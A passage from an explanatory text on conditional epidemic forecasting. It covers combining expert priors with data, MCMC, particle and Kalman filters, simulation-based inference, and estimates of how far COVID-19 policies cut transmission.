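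If all parameter values are ruled out, the model can't reproduce the data. Swallow and colleagues say that the analyst then has to find another model or accept a larger discrepancy. The model's developers set the size of the discrepancy through elicitation and experiments with the model, so it is an expert judgement. A modeller who enlarges it until some parameter values fit should widen the forecasts by the same amount.

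### When the prior and the data conflict

In the policy example, the experts' forecast and the later data were compatible. The gap between 0.91 and 1.05 was 0.14 on the log scale, smaller than the typical gap of about 0.23 expected from the uncertainty in both. Suppose instead that the experts had been far more certain of the multiplier, with a log standard deviation of 0.05, and the later data had suggested an R_t of 1.5.

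Bayes' rule then gives a posterior median of 1.07, with a 90% interval of 0.98 to 1.18. The interval contains neither the experts' estimate of 0.91 nor the data's 1.5, yet on the log scale it is exactly as narrow as it would have been if the two had agreed. A forecaster who looks only at the posterior would miss the disagreement, but comparing the sources first reveals it, because the gap between them is four times its expected standard deviation.

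Goudie and colleagues advise investigating why sources conflict this strongly before melding them. A backlog of tests may have inflated the recent case counts, the experts may have assumed better compliance than the government achieved, or a more transmissible variant may have arrived at the same time as the policy. The first explanation would require correcting the observation model, the second the multiplier, and the third R_t without the policy. Birrell and colleagues add that how to weight conflicting sources is still an open question.

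If the reason for the conflict remains unclear, the model should at least allow for one source being badly wrong. Suppose the forecaster had given a 10% chance to the experts being overconfident and the multiplier's true log standard deviation being 0.3. The later data would raise that chance to 98%, and the posterior median for R_t would be about 1.43, close to the estimate from the data. A heavy-tailed distribution, in which large errors are rare but not almost impossible, has a similar effect, and Davydenko and Fildes allow one for both the data and the experts. If both sources have heavy tails, the posterior may have two peaks, which fairly reflects the unresolved conflict between them.

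Some methods are designed to reject expert advice that doesn't fit the data. *Incorporating Expert Guidance in Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets experts impose a requirement on a statistical flu model, for example that forecasts shouldn't jump from week to week. Flu reports in the United States dip at Christmas because fewer people see a doctor, and statistical models tend to exaggerate the dip. The method searches for a model that meets the requirement with a chosen probability, then checks it on data not used for fitting. If the model fails, the method returns no forecast and notifies the expert. Successful guidance reduced the forecasting error by up to 17%.

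This kind of check cannot detect a wrong multiplier before the new policy starts, because data from the old policy cannot show whether the experts' multiplier of 0.7 is wrong.

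## How is the combined model computed?

Drawing from the posterior takes most of the computing time in a conditional forecast. Running the model forward from the draws under each policy usually takes much less time.

### Why the posterior has no formula

To judge a set of parameters θ, a forecaster needs the likelihood, p(y | θ), which is the probability of the data under those parameters. The data depend on the hidden course of the epidemic, so the likelihood has to cover every course that could have produced them:

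p(y_(1:T) | θ) = ∫ p(y_(1:T) | x_(1:T), θ) × p(x_(1:T) | θ) dx_(1:T)

The integral is a sum over all possible histories, each weighted by its probability. If daily infections could take only 1,000 values, 60 days would allow 10¹⁸⁰ histories. The sum has an exact formula for a few simple models, such as linear ones with normal errors. The SEIR model isn't one of them, because new infections depend on S multiplied by I.

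In a deterministic model, the parameters and the starting state determine a single history. A forecaster can find the likelihood by solving the equations once and comparing the result with the data. The posterior still has no formula, because the constant p(y) in Bayes' rule requires a sum over all parameter values.

This shortcut is safest in a large epidemic, where chance matters less. Swallow and colleagues add that the population should also be well mixed.

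### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws from the posterior without calculating p(y). The simplest version starts from any parameter values and proposes a small random change. It then calculates the prior multiplied by the likelihood at both the old and new values. If this product is larger at the new values, the chain moves to them. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.

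Suppose the chain is at a transmission rate β of 0.30, and the product at a proposed value of 0.32 is 0.4 times the product at 0.30. The chain moves to 0.32 with a probability of 40%, and otherwise stays at 0.30 and records that value again. The unknown p(y) would divide both products, so it cancels in their ratio. Over many steps, the share of steps the chain spends in any range of β approaches the posterior probability of that range.

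In *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025) used MCMC to fit deterministic models to simulated epidemics and to historical ones, including the 1918 influenza pandemic. They discarded the first half of each chain because early draws still depend on the starting point. Neither MCMC nor ordinary least-squares fitting was consistently better. MCMC tended to forecast better before the peak, especially with uniform priors, while least squares did well after the peak in real outbreaks.

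Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) has to solve the model's equations again for every set of parameter values it proposes, which becomes slow for long periods with many unknowns. Bazarova, Jadebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models*, fitted an eight-compartment model to the number of COVID-19 patients in German intensive care units in 2020. MCMC took about 1,000 seconds for 31 days of data and over 19,000 seconds (more than five hours) for 201 days with 21 unknown parameters.

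Stochastic models are even harder to fit. One approach, data augmentation, treats the hidden infections as extra unknowns for the chain to sample. Kypraios (2026), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data*, warns that such chains can explore the posterior very slowly in large populations. Larger populations have more hidden events to sample, and these events depend strongly on one another.

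### A particle filter, step by step

A particle filter approximates the sum over histories with a manageable number of simulated epidemics, called particles. The basic version, which *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) uses with an SEIR model, repeats three steps each time new data arrive:

1. Simulate every particle forward to the time of the new data.
2. Weight each particle by how probable the new data would be if that particle were the true epidemic.
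3. Resample the particles, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose four particles each have 1,000 infections in the last generation but different values of R_t. The reporting fraction is 20%, and reported cases vary around the expected number with a standard deviation of 40. Health agencies then report 270 cases.

| R_t | New infections | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
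| 0.8 | 800 | 160 | 1% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 200 | 12% |
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 240 | 43% |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 300 | 43% |

The weights raise the average R_t from 1.13 to 1.30, although nobody observed R_t. Resampling might then produce one particle with an R_t of 1.0, one with 1.2 and two with 1.5. At the next step R_t changes by a different random amount in each particle, so the two copies diverge. Particles that fit the data badly soon disappear, so the computer simulates plausible epidemics.

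Forecasters check whether too few particles carry the weight with the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σ_i W_i²

Here W_i is particle i's share of the total weight. The four particles above have an effective sample size of 2.6. If one particle had all the weight, the effective sample size would be 1, and resampling would produce only copies of that particle's history.

This collapse is a serious problem when the data have many parts. A particle's weight is the product across age groups, so if it matches three groups well and the fourth badly, the filter will probably discard it, along with its good estimates for the other three. In *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, Temfack and Wyse (2026) ran a standard filter with 1,000 particles on four age groups in Ireland, and the effective sample size repeatedly fell to nearly zero from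 about day 60.

### Estimating the fixed parameters

The particle filter above took the reporting fraction as known, but its weights can also be used to estimate the likelihood of fixed parameters like this one. The average weight before normalisation estimates how probable the new count was, and multiplying these averages over time gives the likelihood estimate. In the example, the estimated probability of exactly 270 cases is 0.0044 with a reporting fraction of 20% and 0.0016 with 15%.

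Particle MCMC uses these estimates in an ordinary MCMC chain. For each proposed set of parameters, it runs a complete particle filter and uses the estimated likelihood in the acceptance ratio. If 15% and 20% had equal prior probability and this were the only count, a chain at 20% would accept a move to 15% about 36% of the time. The estimates are noisy, but the chain's long-run distribution is still the exact posterior because a standard particle filter's likelihood estimates are correct on average. Very noisy estimates make the chain inefficient, since it may stay at the same parameters for a long time if their likelihood was overestimated.

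SMC-squared (sequential Monte Carlo squared) is better suited to data that arrive daily. It keeps many sets of parameters, each with its own particle filter. When a new count arrives, every filter advances one step, and each parameter set gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the count. If the weight becomes too concentrated on a few sets, the algorithm resamples the sets and uses a few particle MCMC steps to spread them out. With 1,000 parameter sets and 200 particles each, it simulates 200,000 epidemics in parallel. Most updates need only the new data, but the particle MCMC steps rerun the filters on the whole history, so they become slower as the epidemic continues.

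More computing does not solve the identification problem described earlier. We could compare reporting fractions in the example only because it started from a known 1,000 infections. In the Irish study, Temfack and Wyse based their priors for the reporting fractions on testing rules and a 2020 antibody survey. The prior means ranged from 18% for people under 25 to 42% for those aged 65 and over. The case data hardly changed these priors, so the estimated number of infections still depended on the outside evidence.

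### Faster filters

The ensemble Kalman filter replaces weighting and resampling with an adjustment to each particle. The size of the adjustment depends on the Kalman gain:

gain = covariance(state, predicted data) / (variance of predicted data + variance of data error)

In the example, the gain for R_t is 0.00345 per case. The particle with an R_t of 0.8 predicted 160 cases, 110 too few, so its R_t rises by 0.38 to 1.18. The particle with 1.5 predicted 30 too many, so its R_t falls to 1.40. The filter also adds random noise to each adjustment to keep the particles from bunching too tightly. Before this noise is added, the new average R_t is 1.28, close to the particle filter's 1.30, and no particle has been lost.

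The formula treats the particles as draws from a normal distribution. This is reasonable in the middle of a large epidemic, but not when an outbreak may either die out or grow rapidly, because the true distribution then has two peaks. Adding more particles does not remove the resulting bias.

Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, tested how this approximation affects accuracy. They replaced the particle filters inside SMC-squared with ensemble Kalman filters and ran both versions on three simulated epidemics with known R_t.

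| | Time with particle filters | Time with Kalman filters | Average error in R_t, particle filters | Average error in R_t, Kalman filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surge and a mild resurgence | 38 min | 8 min | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| A long, slow decline | 65 min | 11 min | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Repeated waves | 63 min | 9 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The Kalman version was five to seven times as fast as the particle version and about as accurate. Since their errors were similar, most of the error probably came from the limited information about R_t in daily cases, not from the normal approximation. On daily mpox cases from the 2022 outbreak in the United States, the Kalman version took about 16 minutes and the particle version took nearly two and a half hours, and their estimates were very similar.

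The forecasts for mpox were less reassuring. Temfack and Wyse held the transmission rate at its latest estimate and forecast two weeks ahead. For the forecast made on 4 August, near the peak, the 95% intervals contained only 43% of the daily counts. A simple statistical model that extended recent trends had a better weighted interval score for that forecast and the next two. From mid-September, the epidemic model scored better on all six remaining forecast dates, and its intervals contained at least 93% of the counts. The August forecasts failed because the transmission rate changed while the model held it constant, and a more exact algorithm would not have corrected this.

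For the Irish data, Temfack and Wyse kept particle filters but resampled each age group separately, so a bad match in one group no longer removed good matches in the others. With 1,000 particles, the estimated log-likelihood had a standard deviation of 0.27 across repeated runs, compared with about 164,000 for the standard filter. However, separate resampling breaks some of the links between age groups within each particle, so the likelihood estimate is no longer correct on average.

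Fitting the model to four and a half months of data took about 11 hours on 16 processor cores, which is fast enough for a weekly forecast but inconvenient for testing many versions of the model. In a 14-day forecast, the 95% intervals contained 13 of 14 daily counts for people aged 25 to 44, 12 for those under 25, and 11 for each of the two older groups. Coverage was below 95% in all four groups, though 14 days are too few to measure calibration precisely. The forecast held each group's susceptibility at its latest value, and Temfack and Wyse warn against reading it as a prediction for changed conditions. To compare policies, a forecaster would have to add the experts' multiplier when running the particles forward.

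### Matching simulations to data

Many agent-based models can be simulated even though their likelihood can't be written down. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) fits these models by drawing sets of parameters from the prior, simulating an epidemic with each set, and keeping the sets whose simulations come close enough to the real data. The CDC's Ebola projections used a rough version of this method.

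The modeller has to decide which outputs to compare with the data and how large a difference to accept, called the tolerance. Comparing only total deaths discards information about timing. A loose tolerance makes the posterior too wide, but a strict one rejects almost every simulation. If one simulation in 10,000 matches and each takes 30 seconds, 1,000 accepted draws would need more than nine years on a single processor.

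Emulators reduce the number of simulations needed. The most common kind, a Gaussian process, fits a smooth surface through the results of a limited set of runs and predicts what the model would produce at other parameter values. It also estimates its own error, which is larger far from any completed run. History matching uses these predictions to rule out parameter values with the implausibility measure described earlier. The modeller then runs the full model at some of the remaining values, builds a better emulator and repeats the process.

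*Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Covasim, an agent-based model of COVID-19, for the county that includes Seattle. An earlier calibration of the same four parameters took over 100,000 runs and nearly 35 days of computing time, while this one used 5,300 runs. The emulators tested 2.56 million parameter combinations in minutes, which would have taken the full model almost two and a half years. After one round 7.2% of the combinations remained, and after four rounds 0.8%. History matching doesn't give the probability of the remaining combinations, so the researchers then used ABC, again with emulators, to estimate a posterior.

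Part of this reduction came from the strong assumption that the model discrepancy and the error in the data were both zero, which rules out more combinations. If Covasim is systematically wrong, the remaining 0.8% may exclude the best values. The method also becomes harder to use with more parameters. A grid with 40 values for each of four parameters has 2.56 million points, but with ten parameters it would have about 10¹⁶. Swallow and colleagues list the poor scaling of Gaussian processes to many parameters or outputs as one of the main obstacles to using them in a pandemic.

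### Neural networks trained on simulations

In neural posterior estimation, researchers simulate thousands of epidemics with parameters drawn from the prior, then train a neural network to estimate the distribution of the parameters from the simulated data. Given the real data, the trained network produces an approximate posterior in seconds. It can also handle next week's data without retraining, as long as the simulator, the prior and the form of the data stay the same.

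This works well when the data are simple. Kypraios used only the final number of people infected, in a whole population or by household, and closely reproduced the posteriors from established methods. Bazarova and colleagues had a harder problem with the German intensive care data. Training and inference took 60 to 71 seconds for 31 days of data and 157 seconds for 201 days, compared with more than five hours for MCMC on the longer period. Some of this speedup came from hardware, because only the network ran on a graphics processor.

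The neural method also fitted the data less closely than MCMC. For the 31-day periods, the average trajectory from its posterior had a typical error of 66 to 99 patients, compared with 14 to 32 for MCMC. Over 201 days, the error was 326 patients for the neural method and 23 for MCMC. A hospital planner would hardly accept that loss of accuracy to save five hours, although it might be tolerable for a first look at many regions.

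The neural posterior can also be too narrow. In *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026), a network's intervals for a simple epidemic model contained the true parameters much less often than they should have. Running an ABC version of MCMC afterwards on the dataset of interest reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) points out that the method targets the true posterior only if the simulator and prior correctly describe how the data arose. If a new policy changes who gets tested, the real data may be unlike anything in the training set, but the network will still produce a posterior.

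### Planning as inference

Many of these algorithms are available through probabilistic programming languages. The modeller writes the model as a program, marking which quantities are random and which correspond to data, and the software computes the posterior. Karami and colleagues used one such language, Stan. Another, PyProb, can control the random choices inside an existing simulator. In *Planning as Inference in Epidemiological Dynamics Models*, Wood, Warrington and colleagues (2021) connected PyProb to the agent-based simulator FRED with only minor changes to FRED's code.

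Wood and colleagues used such tools to search for policies. Instead of conditioning on data that somebody has observed, planning as inference conditions on an outcome that the decision maker would accept, such as never running out of hospital beds:

p(policy | acceptable outcome) ∝ p(acceptable outcome | policy) × p(policy)

The simplest algorithm draws a policy at random, simulates an epidemic under it, and keeps the policy only if the outcome is acceptable.

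The share of kept policies that are of a given type depends partly on how often the search tried that type, so it differs from the chance that such a policy works. Suppose weak, medium and strong restrictions have a 10%, 60% and 95% chance of keeping patients within the number of beds. If the search draws all three equally often, the policies it keeps will be 6% weak, 36% medium and 58% strong. If it drew strong restrictions only 10% of the time and the others 45% each, medium restrictions would make up 66% of the kept policies and strong ones 23%, even though each type would be as likely to work as before.

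A decision maker therefore needs p(acceptable outcome | policy), which comes directly from the conditional forecast. Wood and colleagues also recommend estimating this probability, or keeping only policies whose chance of success exceeds a chosen level. This takes more computation because the computer has to simulate each policy many times.

Wood and colleagues' example shows why the chance of success matters. They wanted to keep the infectious share of the population below 1.45%, a limit based on US hospital beds per person and the share of patients who need a bed. When they used a single best estimate for each parameter of a compartmental model, a 37.5% cut in R_0 was enough. When they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters, the same cut failed in about half the simulations. Staying below the limit with 90% confidence required a cut of about 50%. These figures illustrate the method and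 are not advice about COVID-19, since the model was only crudely calibrated.

The distribution over policies does not account for the policies' drawbacks. A 50% cut and an 80% cut may both be acceptable, but the 80% cut might close far more businesses. Under an all-or-nothing limit, a shortage of one bed also counts the same as a shortage of 10,000. Somebody still has to estimate which measures would achieve the cut, as with the isolation rates in the Ebola projections.

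Wood and colleagues also warn against letting the simulated policy respond to the simulated epidemic. If the simulated government imposes a lockdown only when infections are high, most simulations with few infections will have no lockdown. Conditioning on few infections would then favour doing nothing, even though the lack of a lockdown is a result of low infections rather than their cause.

### Checking the computation

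An algorithm can return a smooth, plausible posterior that is wrong. For MCMC, the standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them with a statistic called R-hat. For long chains it is approximately

R-hat = √((W + B) / W)

where W is the average variance within the chains and B is the variance between their means. Suppose two chains for R_t each have a standard deviation of 0.05, but one is centred on 1.1 and the other on 1.3. Then W is 0.0025, B is 0.02 and R-hat is 3. Values very close to 1 mean that the chains agree. They can still agree by all missing the same part of the posterior, such as the second of two peaks.

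Sequential methods need other diagnostics. In the Irish study, the algorithm accepted about 60% of proposed parameter changes at first but only about 10% by day 70, a sign that it was becoming less efficient. Temfack and Wyse also ran a separate particle MCMC chain, which gave similar estimates. But both algorithms used the same approximate likelihood, so comparing their results could not reveal an error in the approximation.

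A stronger test is to choose the parameters, simulate an epidemic from them, and check whether the algorithm recovers them. In the Irish study's test, with 100 days of simulated data, the true transmission and infection curves stayed within the 95% intervals. The algorithm can succeed on one simulated epidemic by luck, so simulation-based calibration repeats the test many times with parameters drawn from the prior. If the computation is right, 95% intervals should contain the true values about 95% of the time. This test exposed the overconfident neural posteriors. It cannot detect a wrong model, because the same model generates and fits the data.

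In a posterior predictive check, the modeller simulates new data from posterior draws and looks for systematic differences from the real data. If the daily counts in an outbreak regularly swing by 30% but the simulated counts swing by only 5%, the observation model allows too little noise, and the filter will treat reporting noise as changes in transmission. Temfack and Wyse had this kind of trouble with the mpox data. A Poisson model gave unstable estimates, so they switched to a negative binomial.

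A good match does not prove that the parameters are right, since Bazarova and colleagues point out that different combinations can produce similar epidemics. If the combinations differ in the reporting fraction, the modeller could help tell them apart by simulating an antibody survey from each and comparing the results with a real survey left out of the fit.

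## Can the effect of a policy be estimated from past outbreaks?

A forecast for a new policy depends on how much the policy will cut transmission. Experts can estimate this by judgement, as they did for the policy multiplier in the earlier example, but records from the many countries that have already closed schools or ordered people to stay at home should be better evidence than an unaided guess. These records are hard to interpret because governments tend to impose the strictest measures on the worst outbreaks. A simple comparison of outbreaks with and without a measure can therefore make a helpful measure look harmful.

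### Conditioning on a policy and imposing it

Suppose half of all outbreaks are severe and half are mild. A lockdown halves deaths, from 100 to 50 in a severe outbreak and from 20 to 10 in a mild one. Governments lock down in 90% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones.

Severe outbreaks then make up 90% of those with a lockdown and 10% of those without. An analyst who averages the records finds

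with a lockdown: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 deaths

without a lockdown: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 deaths

If somebody imposed the same policy on every outbreak, half of them would still be severe, and the averages would be

with a lockdown: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30 deaths

without a lockdown: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 deaths

In the records, outbreaks with a lockdown have 64% more deaths than those without, even though lockdowns halve deaths in every outbreak. This is because severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both the choice of policy and the number of deaths.

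With s for severity, a for the policy and z for deaths, the two calculations are

conditioning: p(z | a) = Σ_s p(z | a, s) × p(s | a)

imposing: p(z | do(a)) = Σ_s p(z | a, s) × p(s)

The notation do(a) means that somebody sets the policy from outside, whatever the state of the outbreak. The formulas differ only in the weights they give to severe and mild outbreaks, and a conditional forecast needs the weights in the second. The formula given earlier for combining the model, the data and the experts already uses such weights, because it gives today's infections the same distribution under every policy.

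The two calculations agree if the forecaster knows everything about the outbreak that influenced the government's decision. For example, if the forecaster and the government both know that an outbreak is severe, the two calculations give the same answers, 50 and 100 deaths. The calculations differ when the government has information that the forecaster lacks.

An expert asked "what if the government does X?" may treat the policy as evidence about the outbreak. If asked about a lockdown, an expert who doesn't know how severe the outbreak is may reason that a government would lock down only if it had seen alarming data, and forecast 46 deaths. If asked about no lockdown, the same expert infers that the outbreak is milder and forecasts 28. A minister who compares the forecasts will conclude that a lockdown causes 18 deaths, when it would prevent 30. Even an expert who understands lockdowns perfectly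 may mislead the minister in this way, because the question is ambiguous.

A facilitator can remove the ambiguity by asking the expert to imagine that a secret coin toss decides the policy tonight, so that the choice is not evidence about the outbreak. It also helps to ask separately for the probability that the outbreak is severe and for the number of deaths if it is and if it isn't. If the probability of a severe outbreak rises when the facilitator mentions a lockdown, the expert is still treating the policy as evidence about the outbreak. The coin toss has to be secret so that the public still sees a lockdown as a sign that the situation is serious. Frightened people may then stay at home more than the law requires, and the expert should include that reaction because it is an effect of imposing the policy.

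### Regressing R_t on policies

One way to reduce confounding is to compare each country with itself before and after a measure. The usual model multiplies a country's starting reproduction number by a factor for each measure in force:

R_(t,c) = R_(0,c) × Π_i exp(−α_i x_(i,t,c))

Here x_(i,t,c) is 1 if measure i is in force in country c on day t, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient α_i is the strength of measure i, and the measure cuts R_t by a share 1 − exp(−α_i). For example, an α_i of 0.5 means a cut of 39%. Because each country has its own R_0, lasting differences between countries, such as population density, don't distort the estimated effects. Anything that changes at the same time as the policy can still distort them.

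The renewal equation converts R_t into daily infections. Applying the sum over delays used in back-calculation to those infections, then multiplying by the IFR, gives expected deaths. An algorithm, usually MCMC, then searches for values of α_i that make the reported deaths probable.

The assumed delay between infection and death can determine which measure appears to have worked. Suppose a country closes its schools on day 0 and locks down on day 5, only one of these measures works, and deaths peak on day 25. A delay of 20 days would mean that infections peaked on day 5, suggesting that the lockdown worked, while a delay of 25 days would mean that they peaked on day 0, suggesting that the school closures did. Delays also vary from person to person, which makes the peak in deaths less sharp.

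Data from one country are rarely enough to estimate several effects, so modellers use partial pooling. They assume that a measure's effect varies between countries around a common average, and estimate both the average and the variation. Suppose α averages 0.5 across countries with a standard deviation of 0.15, and one country's own data suggest 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3. Weighting the two values by their precision gives 0.58 for that country, a cut of 44% instead of 59%. *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020) explains that estimating each country separately gives noisy results, while assuming identical effects everywhere understates the uncertainty for a new country.

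### Eleven European countries

The best-known study of this kind is *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used daily deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 and the dates of five measures: school closures, isolation of cases, bans on public events, advice to keep a distance, and lockdowns. They assumed that R_t changed only on the day a measure began and that each measure had the same proportional effect in every country, except that the last measure in each country, usually the lockdown, could have an additional effect specific to that country. They took the IFR and the delays from earlier work. Their prior made each measure equally likely to have an effect or none, and was uniform for the combined effect of all the measures.

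The average R_t fell by 82%, from about 3.8 before the measures to 0.66. Estimates for early May ranged from 0.44 in Norway (95% interval 0.26 to 0.61) to 0.82 in Belgium (0.73 to 0.93). Studies based on other data gave similar values. For France, the estimate from hospital records was 0.67, compared with 0.68 from the model. The finding that transmission fell too low to sustain the epidemic therefore doesn't depend on this one model.

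Estimating the separate effect of each measure was much harder. In the model, lockdown accounted for an 81% cut (75% to 87%), and no other measure had a clear effect. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify the other effects because governments introduced the measures within days of each other in March.

A simple case shows why. If every country closes schools and bans events on the same day, and R_t falls by 60%, the data show only that

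α_schools + α_events = −ln 0.4 = 0.92

The schools could account for any share of the 0.92, from none to all. More data on deaths would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not help divide it between the two measures, so the prior determines the division. To separate the effects, the analyst needs data from countries that introduced only one of the measures, and has to assume that the measures work similarly in different places.

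Sweden should have been such a country, because it never imposed a lockdown. Critics reran the published code and found that the model estimated that Sweden's ban on public events cut R_t by 71% (59% to 81%), while the same ban had almost no effect in the other ten countries. The model allowed a local effect only for a country's last measure, which in Sweden was this ban. When the critics changed which measure counted as Sweden's last, the large effect moved to that measure. The definitions allowed such changes, because Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the ban on public events.

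This is a serious objection to using 81% as an estimate for lockdown alone. It also limits the model's use in forecasting, since nobody knows during an outbreak whether the latest measure will be the last. When Flaxman and colleagues let the effects differ freely, they found that lockdown effects stayed large in every country that locked down. But that check relies on measures introduced close together, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the earlier measures.

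The study also estimated that the measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths by 4 May (2.8 to 3.5 million), assuming that R_t would otherwise have stayed at its starting value. Flaxman and colleagues call the comparison illustrative because people would have become more cautious even without orders, which biases the estimate upward. Overwhelmed hospitals would have led to more deaths, which biases it downward. The published interval accounts for neither effect.

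### Forty-one countries

Separating the effects of the measures required data from more countries with more varied policies. Jan K recounts that EpidemicForecasting began collecting policy dates because it needed to know which measures worked in order to make its forecasts. The resulting study, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020), covered 34 European countries and seven others from 22 January to 30 May 2020. Two researchers independently looked up the dates for each country, then compared their entries with each other and with public databases. For the average pair of measures, one was in force without the other on 504 days, added up across countries.

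The model extends the 11-country one by using cases as well as deaths, treating the delays as uncertain, and letting the effect of every measure vary between countries. It estimates effects from growth rates, so it doesn't need the reporting fraction or the IFR. The prior for each effect puts 80% probability on a reduction in R_t and 20% on an increase.

| Measure | Median cut in R_t | 95% prediction interval |
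|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to all the others | 13% | −5% to 31% |

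A negative cut means an increase. The figures for gatherings and businesses are cumulative, so the 42% cut for a limit of 10 people includes the effect of the looser limits. Schools and universities share one estimate because most countries closed both at about the same time.

The average R_0 was 3.3. Closing schools and universities, closing high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to 10 people would bring it to

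3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58 = 0.97

This is just below 1, so some countries may have been able to stop the growth of infections without a stay-at-home order. All the measures together cut R_t by 77% (67% to 85%).

The 13% for a stay-at-home order and the 81% for lockdown measure different effects. In the 41-country data, governments almost never ordered people to stay at home unless all the other measures were in place, so 13% is the effect of adding the order to those measures. Jan K says that the 11-country study used "lockdown" for the whole package of measures. He considers this the right choice for such a small dataset, but thinks it may have encouraged people to see lockdown and doing nothing as the only options.

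Confusing the two figures would cause a large forecasting error. With every other measure in force, R_t in the average country would be about 0.87, and adding a stay-at-home order would lower it to 0.75. Applying the 81% reduction instead would give an R_t of 0.16, far lower than either study estimated for any country.

### How much depends on the form of the model?

Every such model relies on assumptions that are not exactly true. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) examines how much the results depend on these assumptions. It compares eight models, including Flaxman's and an earlier version of the 41-country model, and tests each on six countries that were not used to fit it.

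One of the eight adds the effects of measures instead of multiplying them, so each measure removes a fixed, separate share of the original transmission. Suppose schools account for 25% of transmission and businesses for 35%. Closing either one alone has the same effect in both models, but closing both leaves 40% of transmission in the additive model and 0.75 × 0.65 = 49% in the multiplicative one. With an R_0 of 2.3, R_t would be 0.92 in the additive model, which is low enough to stop the epidemic, and 1.12 in the multiplicative model, which is not.

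A similar problem arises when R_t starts from a different level. The software described by Scott, Gandy and colleagues (2021), in *epidemia*, offers an alternative formula with an upper limit, K, on the reproduction number:

R_t = K / (1 + e^(−η))

Here η is the sum of the effects. If K is 6, a measure that lowers η by 1 cuts R_t by 46% when R_t starts at 3 (to 1.6) and by 59% when it starts at 1 (to 0.41). In the multiplicative model, the percentage would be the same. A government that acts when R_t is near 1 needs to know which formula is right, but data from countries that all acted when R_t was near 3 can't show this.

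The assumption that mattered most in the tests was whether R_t or the growth rate could vary for reasons other than policy. Flaxman's model leaves out this random variation, which Sharma and colleagues call transmission noise. A model without it has to attribute every lasting change in transmission to one of the listed measures. If warm weather lowers transmission in the week that schools close, the model attributes the drop to the closures. Models with transmission noise predicted the left-out countries better, and their estimates changed less when the researchers altered the data or the assumed delays.

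However, noise accounts only for changes whose timing is unrelated to the measures. If people start to keep their distance whenever a government closes schools, the estimated effect of the closures will still include part of that change.

Brauner and colleagues varied their analysis in 206 ways. Closing schools and universities had a large effect, defined as a median cut above 35%, in 96% of them. A stay-at-home order had a small effect, below 17.5%, also in 96%. The effect of closing some high-risk businesses was less stable, falling between those limits in only 58%. These percentages are not probabilities that the conclusions are right. Of the 206 variations, 125 changed only the assumed average delays and the time between infections, and just three changed the structure of the model.

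An independent team supports the result for stay-at-home orders. Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, used their own model to estimate the effects of seven measures from reported cases in 20 countries. Brauner and colleagues note that an early version of that study also found only a small effect for a stay-at-home order on top of other measures. In Brauner and colleagues' own tests, the effect sizes changed with the assumptions, but some measures did better than others in every variation, so the broad ranking of the measures is more reliable than the effect sizes. A ranking may be enough to choose which measure to try first, but forecasting deaths requires the effect sizes.

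Brauner and colleagues also report that their model made well-calibrated forecasts up to two months ahead for countries whose data it had not been fitted to. This is good evidence that the model can predict epidemics under the usual pattern of policy and behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can predict the effect of imposing a policy. In the severity example, a forecaster who predicted 46 deaths with a lockdown and 28 without would be right on average about new outbreaks as long as governments kept choosing lockdowns in the same way, but would wrongly advise a minister against a lockdown.

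### People who act before the government does

Voluntary caution is the hardest confounder to remove. Suppose R_t falls from 3 to 0.75 in the week of a lockdown, but frightened people had already halved their contacts a few days earlier. A regression that includes only the date of the lockdown will attribute the whole 75% cut to it. The lockdown itself lowered R_t from 1.5 to 0.75, a 50% cut. After four generations without a lockdown, infections would be about 5 times their starting level if people stayed cautious, but 81 times if R_t were 3. Using the second figure as the comparison greatly exaggerates the deaths that a lockdown prevents.

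Brauner and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by removing each measure from the data in turn. If the other estimates had changed a lot, a factor missing from the data could have distorted them too. The estimates changed little, both in this check and when the researchers added measures from another dataset. But the check may miss bias from fear that rises just before every strict measure, because such fear is not much like a missing measure. The researchers accept that the check can't provide certainty.

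Mobile phone data on people's movements allow a more direct test. Bhatt and colleagues, who include several members of Flaxman's team, estimated R_t in the same 11 countries without using policy dates, then tried to explain the estimates using the measures, mobility or both. Mobility alone fitted much worse than the measures alone, and lockdown still had the largest effect when the model included both.

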